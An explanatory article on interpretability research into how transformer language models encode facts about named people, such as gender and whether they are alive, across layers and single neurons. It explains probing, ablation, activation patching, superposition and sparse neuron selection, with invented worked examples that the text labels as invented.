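# Where language models represent facts about people: gender, being alive and other attributes, layer by layer

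## What does it mean for a layer to represent a fact about a person?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. As a transformer processes a passage, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. When the passage names a well-known person, the activations encode facts about that person, such as occupation, gender or whether the person is alive, even if the passage mentions none of them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, investigate which layers and units encode such facts and what the model does with them.

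### From a name to an answer

Take the prompt "Emma Goldman. Alive or dead? Answer:". Goldman, an anarchist writer, died in 1940, so a good model continues with "dead".

Before the model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Suppose that "Emma" is one token and "Goldman" another. Many surnames are split into several tokens, but the explanation below still applies. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. At this stage "Emma" has the same vector whether "Goldman" or "Watson" comes next.

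From here on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at one position as

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(ℓ) the output of its other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) The update is a sum, so a layer never starts afresh. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the formula to make this plain: the vector after any layer equals the embedding plus everything that all layers so far have added.

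Attention moves information between positions. At the "Goldman" position, an attention head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP works on one position at a time:

m(ℓ) = W_out · σ( W_in · ( x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) ) )

The matrix W_in turns the stream into a much longer vector, the function σ acts on each entry of that vector separately (roughly, it sets negative entries to zero), and W_out maps the result back to the stream's width. The entries just after σ are the neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined models up to the size of Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, a stream 4,096 numbers wide and 16,384 neurons per layer. In Pythia and some other models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP does not receive the attention output a(ℓ) from its own layer.

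After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position of the prompt by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If the model gets the fact right, "dead" has a high probability.

### Why researchers look at the last name token

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "Emma" therefore can't depend on "Goldman", and they would be the same at every layer if the prompt were about Emma Watson instead. "Goldman" is the first position where the model can combine the two parts of the name. Attention brings in information from "Emma", and an MLP can then respond to the combination. Geva and colleagues focus on the last token of the name for this reason. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) does too, citing several earlier studies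 that found information about an entity concentrated there.

The same rule also means that the question, which comes after the name in this prompt, cannot influence the vector at "Goldman". The model therefore added any information in that vector about being dead without using the question.

Using the last token of a name is an imperfect convention, though. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this token's vector does not in general encode all the tokens of the name, and concludes that relying on it alone may not be the best choice. Failing to find an attribute there is therefore weaker evidence than finding it.

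Gender and being alive are useful to compare because both are binary in the data researchers use, but they differ in how much information a model needs to predict them correctly. Gurnee and colleagues assembled 6,000 stretches of text for each attribute, labelled from the public database Wikidata and split evenly between the two values. The first name "Emma" is nearly enough to predict gender, one position before the surname. It gives almost no information about whether the person is alive, which usually requires identifying the person. Gurnee and colleagues used only the activations at surname tokens to reduce the effect of first names, though attention can still carry information from "Emma" forward to the surname. Gender is also a protected attribute, so it matters in practice how a model computes it and lets it affect later predictions.

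### Decodable, written, read out

To say that a layer "represents" being alive can mean several things. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. (The 2025 work does without the third.) For a layer-by-layer account, information and use both matter, and so does the question of where the information came from. That gives three claims about a layer:

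- An attribute is *decodable* at a layer if an outside classifier can recover it from the activations there.
- A layer *writes* an attribute if its own update adds the attribute to the stream.
- A layer *reads out* an attribute if its attention carries the attribute from the name to the position where the model answers.

A classifier can detect an attribute at a layer that has done nothing with it, because each layer's output is added to what is already in the residual stream. What layer 2 adds is still there at layers 3, 4 and 5 unless something cancels it.

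Researchers test each claim with a different experiment. To test decodability, they train a probe on each layer. They record the layer's activations at the last token of each person's name, for many people whose attribute they know. They then fit a small classifier (often a weighted sum with a threshold) to predict the attribute from those activations, and test it on people held out from training.

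To test whether a component writes an attribute, researchers use ablation. They set the component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, run the rest of the model, and check whether the attribute still appears at the person's name in later layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Researchers can also check whether the ablation changes the model's answer, which tests the broader question of whether the answer depends on the component.

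For read-out, researchers use activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as two prompts and three runs. First, the model processes a source prompt ("Emma Watson. Alive or dead? Answer:") and the researcher saves the activations. Then the model processes a target prompt, the one about Goldman. Finally, it processes the target prompt again, but the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and position with the vector from the source run. If the answer changes from "dead" to "alive", the source vector carried information that determines the answer.

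Now imagine a model with six layers. In layer 1, attention copies "Emma" to the "Goldman" position. In layer 2, the MLP responds to the pair and adds "dead". Layer 3 does nothing relevant. In layer 4, attention at the final position fetches the attribute from the name. In layer 5, the MLP at the name recognises many people whom layer 2 missed and adds the attribute for them too, but no later attention collects it. Layer 6 is idle. A researcher runs all the experiments, with a probe trained on equal numbers of living and dead people. (The numbers are as invented as the model.)

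| After layer | Probe accuracy at the surname | Answer if this layer's MLP output at the surname is zero | Answer with the surname's vector from the Watson run | Answer with the final position's vector from the Watson run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 50% | no MLP here | alive | dead |
| 1 | 50% | dead | alive | dead |
| 2 | 80% | no clear answer | alive | dead |
| 3 | 80% | dead | alive | dead |
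| 4 | 80% | dead | dead | alive |
| 5 | 95% | dead | dead | alive |
| 6 | 95% | dead | dead | alive |

The ablation column points to layer 2 as the layer where the model wrote the attribute. To confirm this, the researcher would repeat the probe with layer 2's MLP switched off and see the signal at "Goldman" disappear. The probe alone would have suggested layer 5, where accuracy peaks, but that layer is irrelevant for Goldman. The last two columns show that layer 4 did the read-out, since the answer depends on the vector at the name up to layer 3 and on the vector at the final position from layer 4 on.

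Even in a model this simple, the experiments need careful reading. If the researcher ablates the attention in layer 1, the model no longer answers correctly, although layer 1 only delivered the first name and wrote nothing about death. Ablation shows that a component is needed, but not that it supplied the fact. The probe helps show where the fact appears, because its accuracy stays at chance after layer 1 and jumps after layer 2.

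It is also easy to make the opposite error and dismiss a layer that does represent the fact. If two layers each wrote "dead" independently, removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, so both would look useless. Heimersheim and Nanda describe real cases in which backup components take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one study, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

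Patching only traces what differs between the two prompts. Goldman and Watson are both women, so swapping them reveals nothing about gender. They also differ in profession, nationality and century, and the patched-in vector carries all of those differences. The question in the prompt narrows down which differences matter, but swapping the whole vector cannot show that the model relied on a separate "alive" signal rather than, say, a birth year.

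### Do the three come apart in real networks?

A probe's accuracy can peak in layers where the information no longer affects the model's output, and be low in layers where it has a large effect. The clearest demonstrations come from systems much simpler than a modern language model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer image transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, a probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from positions that a shape covered, but swapping the vectors at those positions between images no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate at the same positions, yet swapping the vectors flipped the answer. The experiment used synthetic images and a single network, so it shows that this mismatch happens but not how often.

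In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly means finding the most recent one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), but deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one for a random link. Patching located the relevant step in the second layer's attention, since restoring the correct vector just before it repaired essentially nothing and restoring it just after repaired everything.

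When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation itself, they found that depth, which had seemed decodable but unused, does help to steer attention. The result depended on where they intervened, which is a reason for caution with any null result from ablation.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model and broke its direction down into finer features. The features most closely aligned with the probe's weights did not have the largest effect on the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both their alignment and how strongly they were active flipped the behaviour nearly three times as often as those chosen for alignment alone.

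### Directions, neurons and superposition

A probe that computes a weighted sum picks out a direction in the space of activations. Researchers commonly think of attributes as such directions, so the further a vector extends along the "dead" direction, the more strongly it indicates that the person is dead. The idea is older than today's models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is a gender direction, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

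Superposition is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If every feature instead needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features. That seems far too few, since Gurnee and colleagues guess that GPT-3 stores facts about more people than it has neurons (about five million).

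Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Place three features at equal angles around a circle:

- female = (1, 0)
- dead = (−0.5, 0.87)
- athlete = (−0.5, −0.87)

We measure a feature by multiplying the vector by the feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the products. For a dead man who was not an athlete, the vector is (−0.5, 0.87). It scores 1 on "dead" and −0.5 on each of the others, so setting negative scores to zero gives exactly the right values. For a dead woman who was not an athlete, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 on "female", 0.5 on "dead" and −1 on "athlete". Setting negative scores to zero then leaves only the correct features, but at half strength. For a dead woman who was an athlete, all three directions add up to (0, 0), so every feature scores 0 and none can be recovered.

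The scheme works as long as features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Gender and being alive are both rare features overall, because most tokens in ordinary text are not names. But at a name they nearly always matter together, so an overlap between these two is especially likely to cause errors.

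Superposition also affects single neurons. In the example above, a neuron with input weights (0.5, 0.87) responds with 0.5 to "female" alone and with 0.5 to "dead" alone, so a researcher cannot tell from its activation which of them is present. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

Neurons are still worth examining because the activation function σ acts on each one separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, so a feature there may point in any direction.

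Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis in large models, that polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with enough neurons for all its features, and that some representations are not directions. Finding out whether gender or being alive has its own neuron therefore takes experiments, with either k-sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons, or sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions from the activations.

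## How are single neurons for gender and for being alive found?

The claim that a single neuron can represent a person's gender, or whether the person is alive, goes back to a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues. They searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that track more than 100 properties of text, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000, far too many to inspect by hand, so they used k-sparse probes. With k = 1, this means finding the one neuron that best separates, for example, living people from dead people.

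### Passages that end in a name

Gurnee and colleagues needed passages that end in the name of a person whose gender or living status they knew. They used a full copy of Wikidata to list every person with a value for the attribute, then searched for these names in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection EleutherAI used to train Pythia. They dropped names that occurred only once, cut each passage to at most 128 tokens ending in the name, and used no name more than three times per attribute. This produced 6,000 balanced passages per attribute, with an average length of about 115 tokens.

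Each name can appear in at most three of the 6,000 passages, so the passages must contain at least 2,000 different names. A neuron therefore gains almost nothing in score by responding only to Napoleon, but it can score well if it separates the dead from the living in general.

The choice of counterexamples also matters. If a researcher looks for a "politician" neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will pass the test. If the researcher compares them with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will pass. In the gender and alive data, both classes consist of people's names, so a neuron can't pass just by detecting a name, but it could still pass by detecting something correlated with the attribute.

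Some labels are bound to be wrong. When several people shared a name, Gurnee and colleagues took the one with the most properties in Wikidata. A passage about the composer John Adams, born in 1947, would therefore probably get the label of the American president who died in 1826. A second problem is that anyone who died after the text was written but before Wikidata was copied is labeled dead, although the model had no information about the death. This rarely affects gender labels, so a perfect score is harder to reach for being alive than for gender.

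The probes see only the activations at the surname tokens, but the text before the name can still give the attribute away.

### Choosing a neuron

With 16,384 neurons per layer in Pythia 6.9B, fitting a separate classifier to each neuron is feasible, but there are already about 134 million possible pairs and over 700 billion possible triples. Gurnee and colleagues therefore score each neuron separately with a quick formula and keep the best. The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's average activations in the two classes:

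s_j = (1/|P|) · Σ_{i in P} a_ij − (1/|N|) · Σ_{i in N} a_ij

Here a_ij is the activation of neuron j on example i, P is the set of positive examples, such as living people, and N is the set of negative ones. A large negative difference is as useful as a large positive one, since a neuron that activates more strongly for dead people also separates the two groups. The k neurons with the largest absolute scores form the set S.

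Next comes a logistic regression on these k neurons alone. It turns a weighted sum of their activations into a probability that the person is alive:

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ_{j in S} w_j · a_ij)))

Fitting sets the weights w_j and the constant b so that the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. The probe predicts "alive" when p_i exceeds one half. For k = 1, this is a cut-off on a single neuron's activation.

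The last step is to test the probe on examples that played no part in the fit. Let TP be the number of living people whom the probe correctly classes as alive, FP the number of dead people whom it classes as alive, and FN the number of living people whom it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Gurnee and colleagues use it as their main measure.

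This invented example uses one neuron and ten people who were not in the training data. Suppose the fit gave w = 2 and b = −2, which puts the cut-off at an activation of 1.

| Surname | Status | Activation | Probability of "alive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardley | alive | 2.9 | 0.98 | alive |
| Brask | alive | 2.4 | 0.94 | alive |
| Corvell | alive | 1.6 | 0.77 | alive |
| Dunmere | alive | 1.3 | 0.65 | alive |
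| Ellory | alive | 0.2 | 0.17 | dead (wrong) |
| Farrant | dead | 1.9 | 0.86 | alive (wrong) |
| Gossing | dead | 1.2 | 0.60 | alive (wrong) |
| Harrick | dead | 0.1 | 0.14 | dead |
| Inskell | dead | 0.1 | 0.14 | dead |
| Jessamy | dead | 0.0 | 0.12 | dead |

The average activation is 1.68 for the living and 0.66 for the dead, so the neuron's score s on these ten people would be 1.02. The probe classes six people as alive, four of them correctly, so its precision is 0.67. It finds four of the five living people, so its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. Moving the cut-off to 2 would remove both false alarms and raise precision to 1, but the probe would miss three of the five living people and F1 would fall to 0.57.

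An F1 of 0.73 is only slightly better than the 0.67 scored by a probe that ignores the neuron and always predicts "alive", with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Always predicting the positive class gives an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), where q is the share of positive examples. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. With "dead" as the positive class, the same ten predictions give an F1 of 0.67, no better than always predicting "dead". An F1 score for gender or being alive therefore needs to be well above two thirds to be informative.

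### Do better selection methods find better neurons?

The difference of means is crude. A neuron with large activations can have a large difference even if the two classes overlap heavily. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

- The *F-statistic* relates the variation between the classes to the variation within them.
- *Mutual information* measures how much the activation reveals about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship.
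- *L1 selection* trains a probe on many neurons with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, then keeps the neurons with the largest weights.
- *Optimal sparse probing* searches for the best set of k neurons directly.

Optimal sparse probing differs from the rest in that it can judge neurons as a team. Two neurons may be mediocre separately and excellent together, or both excellent and redundant. With labels y_i of +1 and −1, the method looks for the weights that minimise

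Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i · (b + Σ_j w_j · a_ij)) + λ · Σ_j w_j²

subject to at most k of the w_j being non-zero. The first term penalises examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and λ sets how strongly the second term discourages large weights. The algorithm proposes a set of neurons, uses the result to derive a lower limit on the loss that any other set could reach, and repeats. Once the best set found so far meets that limit, the algorithm has proved that no other set does better.

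In practice the guarantee is limited. The researchers searched only the 50 neurons per layer with the largest mean difference, which still leaves over 500 million sets of eight. They also stopped the search after a minute, a limit it often reached for larger k.

The scores below are averages over all features and models, using the best layer each time, so they are not specific to gender or being alive.

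| Selection method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 selection | 0.818 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

For a single neuron, the crude method works as well as any other. For eight neurons, only L1 selection and optimal sparse probing do better, and only slightly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast score to find candidate neurons and layers, then an optimal method to verify them.

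The random neurons do surprisingly well. Part of the reason may be that the researchers filtered each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference before fitting probes. If the random draws came from this pool, they were better than random draws from the whole layer. But we should also expect some signal in almost every neuron. When an attribute shifts the residual stream in some direction, every neuron whose input weights overlap with that direction also shifts a little, so it isn't unusual for a neuron to predict gender somewhat better than chance. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The probes worked with only about ten selected neurons, and random subsets of the same size also carried some of the signal, although the selected neurons' advantage grew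 as the subsets shrank.

To compare models of different sizes, Gurnee and colleagues needed probes for a wide range of k, the number of neurons a probe uses. They used a method they call adaptive thresholding, which starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, fits a new probe to those, and repeats until one neuron is left. Each new fit adjusts the weights to the remaining neurons, so a neuron can gain importance after a related one is removed.

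### The best neuron in each layer

Gurnee and colleagues plotted the top neuron for gender and the top neuron for being alive in each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers. They conclude that individual neurons code for each attribute. They don't name a layer where either attribute first appears or is strongest, and this kind of plot would be a poor basis for naming one.

The top neurons in layers 20 and 21 are separate units, but both may be responding to something that a much earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. Finding good neurons in many consecutive layers could therefore mean that many layers contribute to the attribute, or that one layer wrote it and the others only detect it.

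A fall in the curve is equally ambiguous. One layer might have a single neuron that separates the living from the dead perfectly, while the next spreads the same information over 50 weak neurons. The best neuron would be much worse in the second layer, but a probe on the whole layer would do equally well in both. The curve also doesn't show redundancy, since it looks the same whether a layer has one good gender neuron or three equally good ones. The researchers note that finding the others requires repeatedly removing the top neuron and searching again.

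In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so first-layer neurons depend only on the current token. The best gender neuron in that layer can therefore use only the surname token, not the first name or the preceding text. The surname token is sometimes informative; for example, the ending "-ova" marks many Slavic women's surnames. This neuron's score is a useful baseline for later layers, because only improvements on it can come from the rest of the name or the context.

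Nor does the plot show that the model uses these neurons. When the researchers switched off single factual neurons, the models' answers barely changed.

The study's code repository, *sparse-probing*, posted by wesg52, includes lists of relevant neurons for the original "V0" versions of the Pythia models. EleutherAI has since replaced those versions, so the neuron with the same number in a current model may not have the same role.

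### Larger models have clearer factual neurons

Gurnee and colleagues fitted probes to each of the seven models, using from 256 neurons down to one. Probes on a few neurons detected some features, including factual ones, better in larger models, and only sufficiently large models had single neurons for factual features. Results for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features, such as whether a token contains a digit, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

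Their explanation combines two tendencies. First, following an earlier hypothesis, they suppose that models learn features roughly in order of usefulness for predicting text. Even a small model needs to represent verbs, but the life dates of minor politicians help with few predictions, so only a larger model learns them. Second, a large model can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in program code and shouted text. A one-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse in the larger model.

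The top factual neuron might improve with scale even if the attribute has not become more concentrated. A larger model recognises more people, so every probe on it should do better, whether it uses one neuron or 256. There are also over 40 times as many neurons to choose from. Evidence of greater concentration would have to come from a narrower gap between the probes that use few neurons and those that use many.

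The method doesn't find single neurons for some features. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron that distinguishes false completions of factual statements from true ones. Probes that used only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons and reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

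### Checking what a neuron responds to

A high score shows only that a neuron separates the examples in the dataset, not what it responds to in other text, which makes up nearly all of the model's input.

Gurnee and colleagues used 5,000 passages ending in the names of athletes from five sports, and found a neuron for each sport that picked out its players. They then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the neurons responded to anything connected with their sport, including athletes' names, but the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to anything connected with Canada. Among athletes, being Canadian strongly predicts being a hockey player, so the probe couldn't distinguish the two.

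The score of a neuron that picks out living people could be misleading in the same way, because it doesn't measure how the neuron responds to text without names. This kind of error can be large. Another neuron identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of all its strong activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were so rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples that they barely affected the score.

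Researchers often interpret a neuron by looking only at the texts that activate it most strongly, which is risky. In the 70-million-parameter model, one neuron responded to "prime factors" and to many unrelated phrases. Yet over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 might have called it a neuron for a German word fragment.

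Precision and recall can indicate how a neuron's responses differ from the label. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, one neuron found by probing for verbs responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Similarly, in a search for dead people, a neuron that responded only to dead monarchs would produce few false alarms but many misses.

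Researchers can also multiply a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which next tokens the neuron makes more likely if its contribution passes straight to the end of the model. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire at the end of a sentence and found that they raise the probability of most words with a capital letter. For a gender neuron, researchers would look for "she" and "her" or "he" and "his" among the tokens it makes more likely.

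### Composition can look like superposition

If three neurons together predict an attribute well but no single neuron does, the model may store the attribute in superposition, across neurons that each respond to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the attribute may instead be a combination of others. In their example, a model already has one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football, so a separate neuron for being a living female footballer would add little.

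In a hypothetical set of 800 people, there are 100 for each combination of living or dead, female or male, and footballer or not. The layer has one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for being a footballer, each active for everyone with that attribute and no one else. A probe for living female footballers that uses only the football neuron flags all 400 footballers, 100 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40. With two neurons, the probe flags only 200 people, and F1 rises to 0.67. With all three, it flags only the 100 living female footballers, and F1 is 1.

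A different layer could have three polysemantic neurons that each respond to the 100 living female footballers and to 300 other people who have nothing in common. A single neuron would again give an F1 of 0.40, and the three-neuron probe would again be perfect if none of the other people activated all three neurons. The two layers would therefore get the same scores, even though only the first has a separate neuron for each attribute.

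Which neurons are active together sometimes shows whether they represent separate features or are in superposition. For example, "athlete" is a union of footballers, baseball players and so on. If each athlete activates only one of several sport neurons, the neurons represent the separate sports. In superposition, several would be active for the same person. This check doesn't work for a combination like the living female footballer, because all three neurons are active under either explanation. One would have to check whether the other people who activate each neuron form a recognisable group.

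Superposition does occur in these models. Three neurons in an early layer of Pythia 1B all responded to "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly. Adding up their activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Gurnee and colleagues argue that such phrases are particularly suited to superposition because only one can end at any given token. A model then never has to represent two at once and only has to distinguish a strong total from a weak one. Attributes of people do occur together, so sharing neurons is more likely to cause interference. This is a reason to expect gender and being alive to have their own neurons.

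Being dead could still be a union as well. If a layer had neurons for medieval kings, Victorian novelists and silent film stars, a probe with enough of them would identify many dead people without any neuron for death. Gurnee and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the neurons in a combination are in the same layer. They think real models almost certainly combine neurons across layers, which a probe on one layer at a time cannot detect.

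### Do the findings hold in newer models?

A supervisor of the study later commented under Gurnee and colleagues' forum summary that the results had largely held up, while admitting to being biased. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) included the study's gender, alive, occupation and political party passages in a benchmark of 113 yes-or-no tasks for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also used the study's difference-of-means selection, but applied it to latents, the learned units of a sparse autoencoder, instead of neurons.

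Their scores are AUCs, so they are not directly comparable with those from 2023. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5. For the ten invented people above, the neuron ranks the living person higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.84, although its F1 is 0.73. With a single latent, Kantamneni and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.83 for picking out actors in the 2023 data. On a separate set of historical figures, one latent distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.89, and its activations suggest that it responds to references to women. Probes on the full activation vector scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for journalists, politicians and singers. If actors are similar, the best single unit misses a good part of the information in the layer.

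*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with transcoders on the same 113 tasks, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A transcoder approximates a whole MLP layer with a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across eight transcoders, neurons did at least as well in every model. This is the closest thing to a replication in newer models, but the result covers the whole benchmark and does not isolate gender or being alive.

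The neurons in these models are also a little different. In Pythia, a neuron's activation is a function of one weighted sum of its inputs. In the newer models, the MLP multiplies two such sums:

a_j = σ(g_j) · u_j

where g_j and u_j each come from their own set of input weights. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. The input directions that trigger the two signs are roughly at right angles, not opposite. One shouldn't assume, then, that a neuron that is positive for living people will be negative for dead ones.

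They also tested how far a high probing score can be trusted. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the neuron that best detected it. The average AUC was 0.988, close to perfect, but the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly was almost never the target phrase. For transcoder features, it was the target phrase in about 76% of cases. A neuron can therefore separate a dataset almost perfectly and still respond most strongly to something else. This finding may not carry over to gender, since phrases are a hard case for neurons, as the Pythia results suggested.

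Other recent work supports neurons as a unit of study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for subject-verb agreement. About 200 neurons were enough, as few units as with sparse autoencoders. When they used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons just after the nonlinearity, they needed roughly 100 times as many units. In a task where the model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps. However, these were groups rather than single neurons, and the facts were about places.

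The layers where gender neurons are found depend on how researchers select the neurons. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) counted gender neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using neurons that matter for rewriting text in feminine, masculine or neutral form. Its own selection method found more of them in early layers, while competing methods found more in later ones. The task concerns pronouns and gendered job titles, not the gender of named people, so the counts reveal little about where a model represents that Emma Goldman was a woman. But if methods disagree this much about wording, a layer profile for people's gender that relies on a single selection method needs an independent check. The 2026 study checked its results by masking, or switching off, the neurons that each method had selected, and the competing methods'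 neurons did worse on that test.

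## Does changing a located neuron change what the model says?

Ablating the individual neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for gender and for being alive had very little effect on the models' answers. They gave the models a few solved examples followed by a new name to classify by gender, by occupation or as alive or dead, then checked whether ablating individual factual neurons made the answers worse. They report the result in an appendix without figures, so it is unclear how small a drop they could have detected.

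They suggest that an earlier layer may already have computed the fact, so the neuron only responds to it. Or other components may supply the same information, so the model can do without any one of them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Ablating a group of neurons can distinguish between these explanations. In an invented example, a model's score for "dead" is 5 higher than its score for "alive" on the prompt about Emma Goldman, and three neurons at the surname, in layers 12, 15 and 18, respond to dead people. If all three contribute to this lead, each might add 2, while the rest of the model reduces it by 1. If the MLP in layer 4 computed the fact instead, it might add 6 and the three neurons nothing.

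| Ablated at the surname | Lead of "dead" if layer 4 computed the fact | Lead of "dead" if the three neurons share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Neuron in layer 12 | 5 | 3 |
| All three neurons | 5 | −1 |
| MLP in layer 4 | −1 | 5 |

Ablating one neuron leaves the answer at "dead" in both cases, so a researcher who counts correct answers would see no effect, although the scores already differ. Ablating all three neurons changes the answer only if they jointly produce it.

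The group test needs a control, because removing many neurons can damage a model in general. Removing random groups of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from general damage. A real neuron may also both respond to a fact and strengthen it, and the redundancy may extend to whole layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not report a group test for these attributes.

The effect also depends on the size of the model. The same study found neurons that were active almost only on French text. Setting one of them to zero at every token increased the smallest Pythia model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average, while a similar ablation in the largest model increased it by only 0.2%. Since ablating a neuron that tracks French this closely made so little difference, we shouldn't expect changing a single gender neuron in a model of that size to have much effect.

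### Choosing neurons by their effect

Sparse probing selects neurons whose activations correlate with an attribute. Researchers can instead select neurons by how much they affect the answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did this for BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron at the position of the blank:

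Attr = ā · ∫₀¹ P′(α·ā) dα

Here ā is the neuron's normal activation, P(a) is the probability of the correct answer when the researcher sets the activation to a, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up this slope as the activation rises from zero to ā. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps.

Using only the slope at the neuron's normal activation would take less computation but could be misleading. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" is 0.20 with the neuron at 0, 0.40 at 1, 0.58 at 2 and 0.60 at its normal value of 3. The curve is nearly flat at 3, so the neuron would seem hardly to matter judging by the slope there. Adding up the changes from 0 to 3 gives the full increase of 0.40.

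The formula changes one neuron and lets the others respond, so the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the probability the model would lose if that neuron were set to zero. Like ablation, the score therefore misses neurons with perfect backups, giving them values close to zero.

Some neurons score highly because they help with grammar or wording instead of the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used several phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum, then kept only those shared by most phrasings. They adjusted the required share of phrasings until they had an average of two to five neurons per fact.

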